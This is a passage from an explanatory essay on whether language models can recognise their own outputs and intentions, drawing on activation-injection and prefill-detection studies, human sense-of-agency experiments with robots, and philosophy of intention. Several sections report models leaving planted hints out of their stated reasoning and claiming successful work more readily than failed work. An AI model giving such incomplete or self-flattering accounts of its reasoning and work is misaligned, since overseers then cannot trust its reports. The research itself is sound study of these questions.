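*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models use their stored activity to make this judgement. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first presented the study in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

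Lindsey showed a model an everyday sentence and asked it to say immediately what word came to mind. Lindsey then filled in a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey then altered the model's activity to see whether the answer would change. To get a pattern that represents bread, Lindsey recorded the activity just before the model responded to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for 100 other words. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity on the sentence before the inserted answer, without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, but the explanation was so odd that the model then backed away from it.

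Three comparisons help to rule out simpler explanations.

| Pattern added | Where | Effect on how often the model disowned the word |
|---|---|---|
| The inserted word's | On the sentence, before the answer | Clear drop |
| A random other word's | On the sentence, before the answer | No comparable drop |
| The inserted word's | On the later question about whether the model meant it | No comparable drop |

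The pattern had to match the word and be present before it. The second row shows that disturbing the model wasn't enough, and the third shows that having bread "in mind" while answering the question wasn't either.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the replies. The rates appear only in a plot, but Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 clearly showed the largest drop of the nine released Claude models. Many of the others showed a smaller one. For each model, Lindsey reports the best result over five injection strengths and a sample of layers spread evenly through the network, which tends to exaggerate small effects. If a model disowned the word 90% of the time regardless of what was injected, the lowest rate among 50 independent batches of 50 trials would be around 80%. The small drops in the weaker models are therefore less convincing than the large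 ones.

### Comparator or inference?

The result fits a comparator fairly well. The stored activity serves as the prediction, the inserted word is the actual input, and the model treats a mismatch as a sign that the word was not its own. Lindsey suggests that the network may contain components that check whether an output is likely given the earlier activity. If so, like other comparators, they can be wrong when someone else produces the match. After the injection, the stored activity matched the inserted word, and the model claimed the word as its own although Lindsey had put it there. In much the same way, a well-timed word led Wegner and Wheatley's students to claim a larger part in a stop they had not chosen.

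Alternatively, the model may work out the answer afterwards, by rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" is a word it would have produced. The injection did not change the text, so a model that relied on the text alone should have kept calling the word an accident. But the injection may have changed how the model represented the sentence. If it made a sentence about a clock seem related to bread, the model could conclude that it meant the word without consulting any plan.

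Lindsey checked that models could still repeat the sentence word for word, so the injection did not overwrite the wording. It may still have affected how the models interpreted the sentence. A stricter test would change the planned answer without changing that interpretation, which would require altering the models' activity more precisely than by adding a pattern for a whole concept.

The model, however, clearly inferred the reasons it gave after the fact. People do something similar. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which people chose between faces. When the experimenters secretly switched the choice, many participants failed to notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. In a later experiment, recordings of brain activity showed that such reports drew on both the original decision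 and the false feedback, so a report can be partly grounded in what happened and partly made up.

Models also leave out real causes when they explain their answers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers planted hints in a prompt, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time. So even when a model correctly reports that it meant an answer, its explanation of why may be wrong.

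### Replacing the stored question

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a similar check in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose internal activity outside researchers can alter. They gave the model open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and told it to answer, then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The model usually settled on one of a few topics before writing anything.

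In one condition, the researchers started the model's answer with "Haggis is", and the model correctly reported a prefill. They then replaced its stored activity for the open request with activity from a request to describe haggis. Across five topics, this replacement lowered the probability of reporting a prefill from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

Conversely, when the model had chosen a food freely, the researchers could make it report a prefill by replacing the stored activity with the activity for haggis. This produced false reports for all eight topics they tried, although the best moment for the replacement varied.

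G. and Lindsey interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the replaced activity represents the user's request as well as any plan for answering it. After the replacement, the activity in effect represents a request to describe haggis, which an answer about haggis fits. A model with no stored plan that only checked whether the answer suited the question should behave the same way. Lindsey's earlier experiment is better in this respect because it added one concept and left the rest of the activity in place.

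The experiment is more informative about when the check happens. Replacing the activity after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to consider whether there had been a prefill, was enough to produce the effect. The explicit check in this model seems to run only when someone asks for it, whereas a robot's comparator runs while the arm moves.

G. and Lindsey also found a signal that appears even when the model isn't asked anything. They measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of a model's predictions for the next token. Each of five models read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit similar to the bit) in models with about 70 billion parameters, and almost zero in those with about 2 billion.

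The base version of Llama, trained only to predict other people's text, didn't show this difference. G. and Lindsey point out that such a model isn't exposed to the consequences of its output during training, so nothing teaches it to recognise that output as its own. The difference appears after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The entropy signal was separate from the explicit report. The model's verdict stayed the same when the researchers transferred only the part of the replaced activity that represents surprise and entropy, but it flipped when they transferred everything else. This loosely resembles the division between a feeling and a judgement of agency, since an automatic signal tracks the model's own text but the verdict does not use it.

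### Noticing that something is odd

In another test, Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might be injected and asked whether it detected one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, compared with just past halfway in the prefill experiment, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

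Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), also found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Base models, which have not had the further training, could not tell injections from control trials. Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 4.6% to 24.1% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. What a model reports therefore depends partly on how readily it makes such claims, as well as on what it detects.

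In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that these tests may show only that a model can detect when something is unusual. In Lindsey's test, an injection and an unusual state always occurred together. Singh and colleagues added a condition with no injection, in which ordinary text in the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four openly available models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two cases.

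This criticism applies less to the prefill experiment, because a random pattern is also unusual and did not lead the model to accept the inserted word. But Singh and colleagues also require that a report come from a representation of the model's own state. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and be right every time, without representing anything about itself. Similarly, a check could flag "bread" as unlikely after a sentence about a clock without representing whether the model had planned the word.

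### Text in the model's own voice

Random words are easy for a model to disown, but Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted whole passages that the model could plausibly have written. They started with harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games, and kept only those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rephrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn, and afterwards asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

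Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mislabeled its own text as inserted. Averaging the 35% detection rate with its 100% accuracy on its own text gives 67.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. With more help in the prompt, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. However, warning models in advance about possible prefills also led to more false alarms.

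When text was inserted at the start of its answer, Opus 4.5 flagged the insertion but went along with it in 28% of cases. When the text was inserted in an earlier turn, the model returned to its usual preference without flagging anything, also in 28% of cases. Going back to "independent games" is therefore poor evidence that a model has recognised the inserted answer as someone else's, since it may just be stating its preference again.

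Style seems to matter most for detection. Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase it, and less often when it imitated the target model's own responses. Hidden formatting tags in some transcripts also affected the results, and Opus 4.5 sometimes gave them as its reason.

Wang and colleagues also used transcripts of models fixing software problems. Opus 4.5 was good at identifying its own work in these transcripts but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled most of the coding work it was asked about as not its own, including most of its own successes. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to label a transcript as their own if the attempt had succeeded.

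In a more controlled test with 2,772 items, Opus 4.6 did best. Given one original turn and one replaced turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time. Some models could therefore detect replaced turns when asked, but models almost never mentioned a replaced turn when they only had to continue a conversation.

The wording of the question also matters. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) put Lindsey's question to ten openly available models, which claimed an average of 25.3% of inserted answers as intended. Asking about tampering instead of intention produced quite different results.

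### Familiar style and authorship

Researchers have also asked models to recognise their own writing outside the conversation in which they produced it, with conflicting early results. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) recounts that Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to recognise their own summaries, and that others found this ability in a trained assistant but much less of it in its base model. Lindsey cites another 2024 study in which models picked the answer they rated best, whether or not they had written it. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested several models and reports systematic failure.

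The positive results may only show that a model recognises a familiar style, in which case it would also mistake other people's writing in that style for its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides evidence for this from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had to say whether it had written one-sentence summaries and other texts.

| Text | Probability that the model claims it |
|---|---|
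| Its own summaries in its usual role | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Its own summaries in the role of a librarian | 0.89 |
| Its own summaries in the role of a pirate | 0.05 |
| Summaries written by people | Close to 0 |
| Famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence | Close to 0 |

The same network wrote the librarian's summaries and the pirate's. It labeled the librarian's as its own but not the pirate's, because only the librarian sounds like its usual assistant role. It was also about as confident about a base model's summaries as about its own. If "own" means "produced by this network", the model was wrong about the pirate's summaries and right about the others at least partly by luck.

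The model does not claim to have written the famous texts, even though it has memorised them and can predict them very easily. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a model claims any text it can easily predict. The model could still be relying on style, since the Declaration of Independence doesn't read like a chatbot's summary, or it may have learned who wrote the Declaration.

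An outside observer might learn more from a model's internal activity than from what the model reports. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) trained classifiers on this activity and found signs of authorship in almost every layer. But we don't yet know how much of the information these classifiers used is available to the model when someone asks it directly.

### Predicting its own behaviour

A model that could predict what it would write would have a better basis for judging what it had written. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises work by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first had information about itself that the records lacked.

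Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion about models' knowledge of language. A model's statements about whether a sentence was grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. As Lindsey explains, Song and colleagues think that models predict each other better the more similar they are. A model is most similar to itself, so on this view it could predict itself well without introspection, just as an identical twin would predict a person's choices well without access to that person's thoughts.

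Newer evidence is more favourable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces tests meant to separate self-knowledge from what an outsider could infer, and reports that leading models have special access to their own behaviour, though success does not simply carry over from one task or model to another. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters according to hidden preferences. With enough of this training, some models could accurately report the preferences without having been trained to report them. The parts of the network that mattered for choosing and for reporting overlapped more in the accurate models.

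Even if a model could predict its own output perfectly, it would know only how likely it was to write each word. The calculation with "time" and "bread" also requires knowing how likely someone else was to insert that word. Two assistants running on the same model would each predict the other's text perfectly, but neither could use those predictions to tell which of them had sent a given email.

### Judging effects

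None of these tests measures whether a model can tell what the text caused, which requires judging causes from a record of events. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) describes the standard task that psychologists use to study illusions of causality. Participants see a series of cases where a possible cause is present or absent and an outcome does or doesn't follow. An earlier paper with the same title (2024) adapted the task for language models by describing 20 to 100 cases in words and asking for an answer from 0 to 100.

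In every problem, the contingency was zero, as with the lamp that came on equally often whether or not the robot pressed its switch. The correct response is that there isn't enough evidence of a causal link.

The design detects a model that reports a cause without evidence of one, but it can't show that a model is using contingency properly, because a model that always answered 0 would get every problem right. A fair test also needs problems in which the cause has an effect. The model in this task is judging someone else's record. To judge its own, it would also have to identify which actions were its own, and mistakes in doing so can create an apparent contingency where none exists.

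Suppose a model and somebody else each make ten attempts to fix a program, and each succeeds five times. The model, like those with a bias towards success, claims 80% of the successful attempts and 40% of the failed ones as its own, regardless of who made them.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts the model claims | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Attempts it disowns | 2 | 6 | 25% |

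There is no real difference between the model and the other programmer, but the record as the model reads it shows a difference of 42 percentage points in the model's favour.

Order in time can mislead a model in a simpler way. Suppose a test fails, the model edits a file, and the test then passes. The edit looks like the cause because the success directly follows it in the transcript, but a colleague may have fixed the same fault in another file at that moment. Rerunning the test would not distinguish these explanations, because it should pass either way. If the model undoes its edit and the test still passes, the edit was not needed. A model with tools can carry out this intervention, which gives it an advantage over one that only reads records.

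G. and Lindsey note that they did not test recognition in this kind of work, where the model's own text alternates with large amounts of text from tools and files. A sense of agency would be most useful here, because one early wrong attribution can affect many later decisions.

### Written, meant and brought about

The transcript of an assistant that manages someone's calendar might contain an email asking the organiser to cancel Tuesday's meeting, followed by a notice that the meeting has been cancelled. The assistant may not have intended to write the email, and even if it did, the organiser may have cancelled for another reason.

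| What happened | Did the assistant write it? | Did it match the assistant's plan? | Did the assistant bring about the cancellation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It planned to write "Thursday" but wrote "Tuesday", and the organiser cancelled Tuesday | Yes | No | Yes |
| It wrote "Tuesday" as planned, but the organiser had already cancelled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone inserted the email it was about to write, and the organiser acted on it | No | Yes | No |

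Tests of self-recognition address the first question. Lindsey's experiment addresses the second, at least if a match with earlier activity is enough to show that a model "meant" something. A model that relied on such a match would wrongly claim the email in the last row. The third question depends on what the organiser knew and when. The mail server's log could settle who wrote the email, but to find out whether it had any effect, the assistant would have to check whether the meeting was still on when the email arrived.

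## Why do people see intentions in machines that respond to them?

The timing of events affects what people believe about others as well as themselves. Someone who speaks to a robot and sees it turn its head half a second later may well feel that it is listening, even if a microphone only switches on a motor. Psychologists have found the same tendency with things much simpler than robots.

### Moving shapes and a furry object

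In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. One described the film in geometrical terms, while the other 33 described living beings, usually people, and often told of fights and chases.

Timing helped determine which actions the students saw. When one shape touched another and the second then moved off, the students saw a blow. When two shapes moved at the same time without touching, one seemed to chase or lead the other. But Heider and Simmel did not test the same movements with their timing scrambled, so we can't tell from their experiment how much these impressions depended on timing. The shapes also did not respond to the students watching them.

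In 1998, Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar furry object, which had a face for some infants and not for others. The object beeped or flashed a light, either in reply to the infant's own sounds and movements or regardless of what the infant did. It then turned to one side. Infants tended to look the same way, as they would follow a person's gaze, if the object had a face or had responded to them, but not otherwise.

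A history of well-timed responses could therefore take the place of a face. Infants who followed the object's turn treated its front as pointing to something worth looking at, but this doesn't show that they thought it had intentions. Well-timed responses may also not be enough when they are directed at somebody else. Beier and Carey later found that the reaction of infants who watched such an exchange also depended on the social context.

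### Explaining a robot's behaviour

Researchers can ask adults directly how they explain what a machine does. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 people 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had a slider between a mechanical explanation, such as a calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, such as curiosity or a desire. Scores ran from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

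The average score was 40.7. Marchesi and colleagues report that this was reliably above 0, but almost any use of the slider would produce that result because the scale starts at 0. The differences between stories are more informative. Their average scores ranged from 10 to 78, even though the robot was always the same.

The published scores also suggest that it matters whether iCub appears with another person. Eight of the nine stories that averaged above 50 showed iCub with one other person. The 11 stories with one person averaged 54, while the 21 without a complete human figure averaged 35. The two stories with two people averaged only 29. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested whether people's answers to similar scenes varied together, which would not reveal a difference in average scores. The stories also differed in what iCub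 was doing, so the person's presence may not explain the higher scores. Photographs also cannot show how quickly a robot responds.

People also differed. Of the 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations on average and 27 towards mental ones. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a new version of the task, developed to measure such differences.

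### Feeling less in control beside a robot

Choosing a mental explanation on a slider takes no effort, and people who do so may not mean it literally. A less direct sign that people see intentions in a robot is a change in their own sense of agency when it shares their task. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested this with Cozmo, a small toy robot, in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*.

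In the first experiment, 30 people watched a balloon inflate towards a pin on a screen. They could stop it by tapping a cube, and they lost fewer points the later they tapped. If the balloon burst, they lost the most. In half of the blocks, Cozmo moved away and went into sleep mode. In the other half, it stayed active beside its own cube and could also stop the balloon. If it did, the participant lost nothing. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 8 how much control they had felt over the outcome.

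When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they reported less control if the robot Cozmo could also have acted than if they were playing alone. A second experiment replaced the robot with an air pump that had the same influence on the game, and ratings of control did not fall. In a third, ratings fell by similar amounts whether the partner was a robot or a human.

Ciardo and colleagues conclude that people lose some of their sense of agency when they see a partner as an intentional agent. They attribute this to the effort of considering what the partner might do, which interferes with choosing one's own action. This fits the finding by Chambon and colleagues that people feel less control when an action is harder to select.

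It is hard to tell how much of this impression came from the robot and how much from the experimenters. They told participants that Cozmo was trying to improve its score in every game, and they showed Cozmo in a ranking of players. However, they did not say that a person was controlling it, and they describe any attribution of intention as spontaneous. An awake robot also differs from a pump in ways other than apparent intention.

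A simpler explanation is that the ratings were accurate. When participants play alone, the balloon survives if they tap and bursts if they don't, so the contingency between tapping and survival is 1. If a partner would save the balloon in 60% of the trials in which participants did nothing, the contingency is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Participants who reported less control would be right, whatever they thought of the partner's mind. The main evidence against this explanation is the pump, which should have lowered the contingency too.

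People can also rate their own agency lower when they work with a machine that nobody presents as a social partner. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) describes a flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues in which people felt less responsible for a manoeuvre the more of it the autopilot handled. It also describes a game in which a computer ignored only the player's wrong commands. When the controls were slow to respond, this assistance increased the player's sense of agency. A lower rating therefore does not by itself show that someone has attributed intentions to the machine.

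### When ratings and binding diverge

In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, Le, Burke and Bayliss adapted the balloon game for two online experiments, with 123 and 102 people in the final analyses. The partner was now only a smiling emoji called Bobby that followed a fixed program. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. Bobby could step in on 30% of trials, but only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

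Participants rated their control from 1 to 100. They also held down a key to reproduce the interval between the tone that sounded when they stopped the circle and the circle's change of colour. The table gives the reproduced interval as a proportion of the true one, so a lower number means stronger temporal binding.

| Condition | Control, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Interval, first experiment | Interval, second experiment |
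|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 68.7 | 71.6 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watches but cannot act | Not tested | 69.7 | Not tested | 0.87 |
| Bobby can also act | 63.5 | 62.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People reported less control but showed stronger binding when Bobby could act than when they played alone. Psychologists often express the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which divides the average difference by a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the ratings of control, d was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.58 in the second. For binding, it was 0.24 and 0.28. Le and colleagues put the corresponding effect on ratings in Ciardo's work at 0.6.

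Le and colleagues conclude that both changes depended on Bobby being able to act. The ratings support this, since they hardly fell when Bobby only watched. The binding result is less clear, because binding with Bobby watching was between the other two conditions and did not differ reliably from either. Even the evidence that binding was stronger with an active Bobby than without Bobby was modest.

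They suggest that binding increased because participants could have left the job to Bobby but chose to do it themselves, or because they needed to keep their own actions distinct from Bobby's. On either account, a partner can strengthen the feeling of agency while weakening the judgement of it. The two results need not conflict. A participant could be sure that their key press caused the circle to stop and also think that the outcome depended less on them, because Bobby might have stopped it anyway.

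An older experiment with a computer partner gave a different result for binding. *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes how Obhi and Hall had people tap a touchpad to produce a tone, supposedly together with a computer behind a curtain. The participant always produced the tone, yet there was no binding, even when participants believed they had caused the tone themselves. Unlike the computer, Bobby had a name and a face, but the tasks and measures also differed, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

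How readily people attribute human traits to non-human things also did not predict how they reacted to Bobby. Le and colleagues measured this tendency with a questionnaire, and its scores were almost unrelated to the measures of control (correlation of −0.04) and binding (0.05).

### Binding for someone else's action

People also show binding when they watch another agent act. Psychologists call this a vicarious sense of agency, but they use the term in two ways. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* uses it to mean mistaking another's action for one's own, as some of Wegner's participants did with another person's hands. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, apply it to people who know that somebody or something else acted.

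Earlier studies had found binding when a robot physically pressed a key, but not when it produced a tone through a wireless command. Roselli and colleagues asked whether people need to see the movement for binding to occur. They built a "ghost button" that sank by itself. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later, and participants used a clock hand to report when they had heard it. In the comparison condition, the tone came at a random moment with nothing before it.

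Among the 41 people in the final analysis, the tone seemed to come 88 milliseconds earlier when it followed the ghost button than when it played alone (d = 0.63). In a separate group of 35 people who pressed a button themselves, the shift was about 105 milliseconds (d = 0.98). A machine's action can thus produce substantial binding even when nothing visible performs it.

The comparison condition makes it hard to say why. Participants who saw the button sink knew a tone would follow in 250 milliseconds, but they had no warning when the tone played on its own. Roselli and colleagues tried to rule out a learned association by changing the tone's pitch in 30% of trials, which made no difference to binding. But the delay never changed, so people could still learn when to expect a tone. A flash of light 250 milliseconds before the tone would have given the same warning without suggesting an action.

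The recordings of brain activity are inconclusive. An early response to the tone was weaker when people had pressed the button themselves, but not reliably weaker after the ghost button. Roselli and colleagues report that a slightly later response, the P2, was weaker after the ghost button, and interpret this as a sign of vicarious agency. However, their averages were −0.57 with the button and −1.71 without it. The P2 is normally a positive wave, so these figures look more like an increase. Some noise from the button's movement also remained in the recordings.

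Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues used a better comparison in *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*. Participants reproduced the interval between two events, which in the control condition were two computer-generated tones, so an event always came first. In an experiment with 32 people, some showed about as much binding when the robot Cozmo pressed a key as when a person did. Others reproduced Cozmo's intervals about as accurately as those between the two tones.

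Pascolini and colleagues suspected that the first group saw Cozmo as an agent and the second saw it as a machine. To test this, they recruited 112 more people to play a five-minute game in which Cozmo tried to tap a cube before the player pulled it away. For half of the players, Cozmo seemed to act by itself and looked cheerful or disappointed after each turn. The others could see the experimenter operating it.

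Afterwards, only the group that had met the seemingly independent Cozmo showed binding for its key presses. In the other group, binding was no stronger than between the two tones. Pascolini and colleagues report d = 0.62 for the difference between the groups, although their test statistic and sample size imply about 0.51. They did not preregister the study (publish their analysis plan in advance).

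One argument is that binding for a robot's action requires people to see the robot as having intentions. Participants who explained Cozmo's behaviour in more mental terms showed more binding, and this statistically accounted for the effect of the game. But they answered these questions after the binding task, so the order of influence is uncertain. In addition, only one group could see the experimenter controlling Cozmo's key presses during the binding task. These participants may have linked the tone to the experimenter's command instead of Cozmo's press, which would weaken binding between press and tone whatever they thought of Cozmo's mind.

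*When performing actions with robots* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people developed a sense of joint agency, the sense that "we did it", with the humanoid robot iCub when the researchers presented it as an intentional agent. If intention is necessary, however, the ghost button should not have worked, since people have little reason to attribute an intention to a button that sinks by itself. The simplest explanation for both results is that much of the ghost button's effect came from the warning it gave. Alternatively, people may believe a machine caused a tone without thinking that it meant to, as Buehner's experiments suggest. Testing the ghost button against two unrelated events would help decide between these explanations.

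### How much the attributions reveal about the machine

People's attributions are good evidence of what makes them sense that something is an agent. Movement that closely follows another movement, or responds to the observer's behaviour, is often enough. Treating responsive things as agents is sensible for someone who mostly meets people and animals, because things that respond promptly and flexibly are usually alive. Engineers can trigger the same sense with simple parts. A sound sensor, a motion detector, a beeper and a lamp could reproduce most of the furry object's responses to the infants.

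To use people's impressions as evidence that a machine has intentions, we also need to know how often people see intentions in machines that have none. Suppose observers see intentions in 80% of machines that have them and in 60% of those that don't, and that the two kinds are equally common. When an observer sees intentions in a machine, the probability that it has them rises from 0.5 to only 0.57. If observers were wrong about only 5% of the machines without intentions, it would rise to 0.94. The experiments with shapes and simple devices suggest that such mistakes are common. Nobody can measure how often people recognize intentions in machines that do have them, because researchers have no agreed examples of such machines.

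People can also detect a real intention but attribute it to the wrong agent. Heider and Simmel arranged the movements of the shapes in their film, so a viewer who saw a chase may have understood it correctly. In Pascolini's study, the experimenter controlled Cozmo remotely in both groups, so the intention behind every key press was the experimenter's.

Even the people who showed binding for Cozmo did not say that it had much of a mind. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated its mental abilities 4.3 on average, compared with 2.3 in the other group and about 8.3 for the human experimenter. Someone's reaction to a machine may therefore be a poor guide to what they would say about it on reflection.

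An opposing view is that attributing intentions is justified whenever doing so predicts behaviour well. Marchesi and colleagues take this approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls it the intentional stance. They write that people may treat robots as if they had mental states, whether or not the robots have them in the human sense, and that the best explanation to adopt is whichever works best.

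Some attributions are still wrong on this view, because they predict poorly. Someone who thinks the furry object wants to talk to the infant will expect it to answer babbling but ignore a slammed door. If a sound sensor controls the beeper, the object will beep at both, as a description of the sensor would lead us to expect. The attribution is harder to dismiss when a robot finds its way to a cup however someone rearranges the furniture. Saying that the robot is trying to reach the cup predicts where it will end up after the furniture moves, which a list of its motor commands for one arrangement can't do.

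## Does detecting its own effects give a machine intentions?

Research on the sense of agency suggests another argument for attributing intentions to a machine, based on how it works instead of how well the attribution predicts its behaviour:

1. The system detects which events depend on its actions.
2. It represents itself as the cause of those events.
3. It selects actions because of the effects it expects.
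4. So it acts with intentions.

Some robots can detect which events depend on their actions. Stoytchev's robot identified the markers that moved with its commands, though a hidden common cause could have made it pick the wrong ones. Whether this ability gives a robot intentions depends on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What does an intention require?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. Someone can intend to turn on a lamp this evening, press a switch with the intention of lighting the room, or turn on the lamp intentionally. A theory of intention has to explain how these are connected.

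The philosopher Donald Davidson began with the intention with which someone acts. In 1963 he proposed that a "primary reason" explains an action, and that it consists of a desire for some end and a belief that the action will achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson added that the reason must also cause the action. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and know that Gus sells it, but if that desire did not help cause him to go, he did not go for the soda.

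The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that philosophers widely regard an intention as requiring some belief like "if I do this, that will follow", along with something that motivates the agent. Detecting its own effects can give a machine such a belief. A robot that has pressed a switch at random moments, and found that a lamp lights only after a press, has the information it needs to press the switch in order to light the lamp. But if the robot has no use for light, it has the belief without any desire to light the lamp.

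In one of Davidson's examples, someone flips a switch, which turns on a light and also alerts a burglar. Davidson treats these as three descriptions of one action, which is intentional under the first two but not the third. A robot with an excellent sense of agency would register all three as its own doing, so it can register far more than it intends.

Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that a desire and a belief are not enough for an intention, because they don't settle what someone will do. People can want clean teeth and know that a dentist would clean them, but do nothing about it until they intend to go. Likewise, a robot may assign a high value to a lit room and correctly predict that pressing a switch would light it, but it isn't committed to doing so while its controller is still comparing this with recharging the battery.

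Elizabeth Anscombe explained intention without treating it as a separate mental state. She connected intentional action with a special sense of the question "Why?", which asks for the agent's reason. She also compared a shopper's list with the list of a detective who follows the shopper and writes down what goes into the basket. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes the contents of the basket, while the detective changes the list.

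A robot can record the effects of its actions without trying to bring any of them about. If a lamp stays dark after the robot presses a switch, a robot that only keeps such a record lowers its estimate of how well the switch works. A robot that is trying to light the room can use the same data, but it treats the dark room as something to correct, so it presses again or looks for another switch.

### Registering an effect and acting for its sake

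A system can register its effects without wanting them. It can also pursue an effect without registering that it was the cause.

| | Registers itself as the cause | Acts for the sake of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stoytchev's robot, moving at random | Yes | No |
| Chess program | No | Yes |
| Patient who disowns a purposeful movement | No | Yes |
| Student in the cursor experiment, when the confederate forced the stop | Partly | No |

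Stoytchev's robot classified its markers as "self", but it was not trying to move any of them to a particular place. Seitzer and colleagues' influence measure likewise identifies what an arm could affect, even if affecting it serves no goal of the arm's controller.

A chess program calculates what could follow from each legal move and picks the move with the best prospects. It does not need to record which results it caused. If its opponent blunders, the program's evaluation of its position rises just as it would after its own brilliant move. The same program can play White and Black in turn without marking either side as itself.

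Some people with schizophrenia pick up a comb, use it correctly and report that an outside force moved their hand. A follower of Anscombe could doubt that this action is fully intentional, because the patient gives no reason of their own for it. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates purposeful activity, such as a spider's, from intentional action and from the acts of self-conscious agents. The patient's movement is at least purposeful, since the hand adjusts to where the comb is. The students in Wegner and Wheatley's cursor experiment made the opposite mistake to these patients when they claimed some intention for stops that the confederate had forced.

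The chess program is the hardest case for the argument, because it seems to choose actions for their expected effects without representing itself as a cause. A defender could reply that it does represent its moves as causes, since it calculates what each would lead to. This is true, but it is a much weaker claim than the argument's wording suggests. To calculate the effects of a move, the program needs only a variable for the move and a rule for what follows from it, not a concept of itself as something that makes moves, wins games and could have played differently in a past game.

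A system can even reason correctly about its own actions without such a concept. The agent in *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) treats its actions as interventions, so it avoids the mistake of the model that took its own choice of a box as evidence of where the prize was. It needs only separate rules for updating on actions and on observations.

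The claim that a system "represents itself as the cause" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the system has a model in which its actions have effects. Choosing actions for their effects requires such a model, at least when the choice rests on predictions. The claim could also mean that the system identifies particular events as its own doing, or has a concept of itself. The chess program chooses moves for their effects without either of these. A sense of agency helps a system learn what its actions do, but a programmer can also supply that information, as with the rules of chess.

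### Acting because of an expected effect

Choosing an action for its expected effect is different from choosing it because of its past effects. The babybot repeated movements that had made the mobile move, but it predicted nothing, so it had no counterpart to the belief in Davidson's account.

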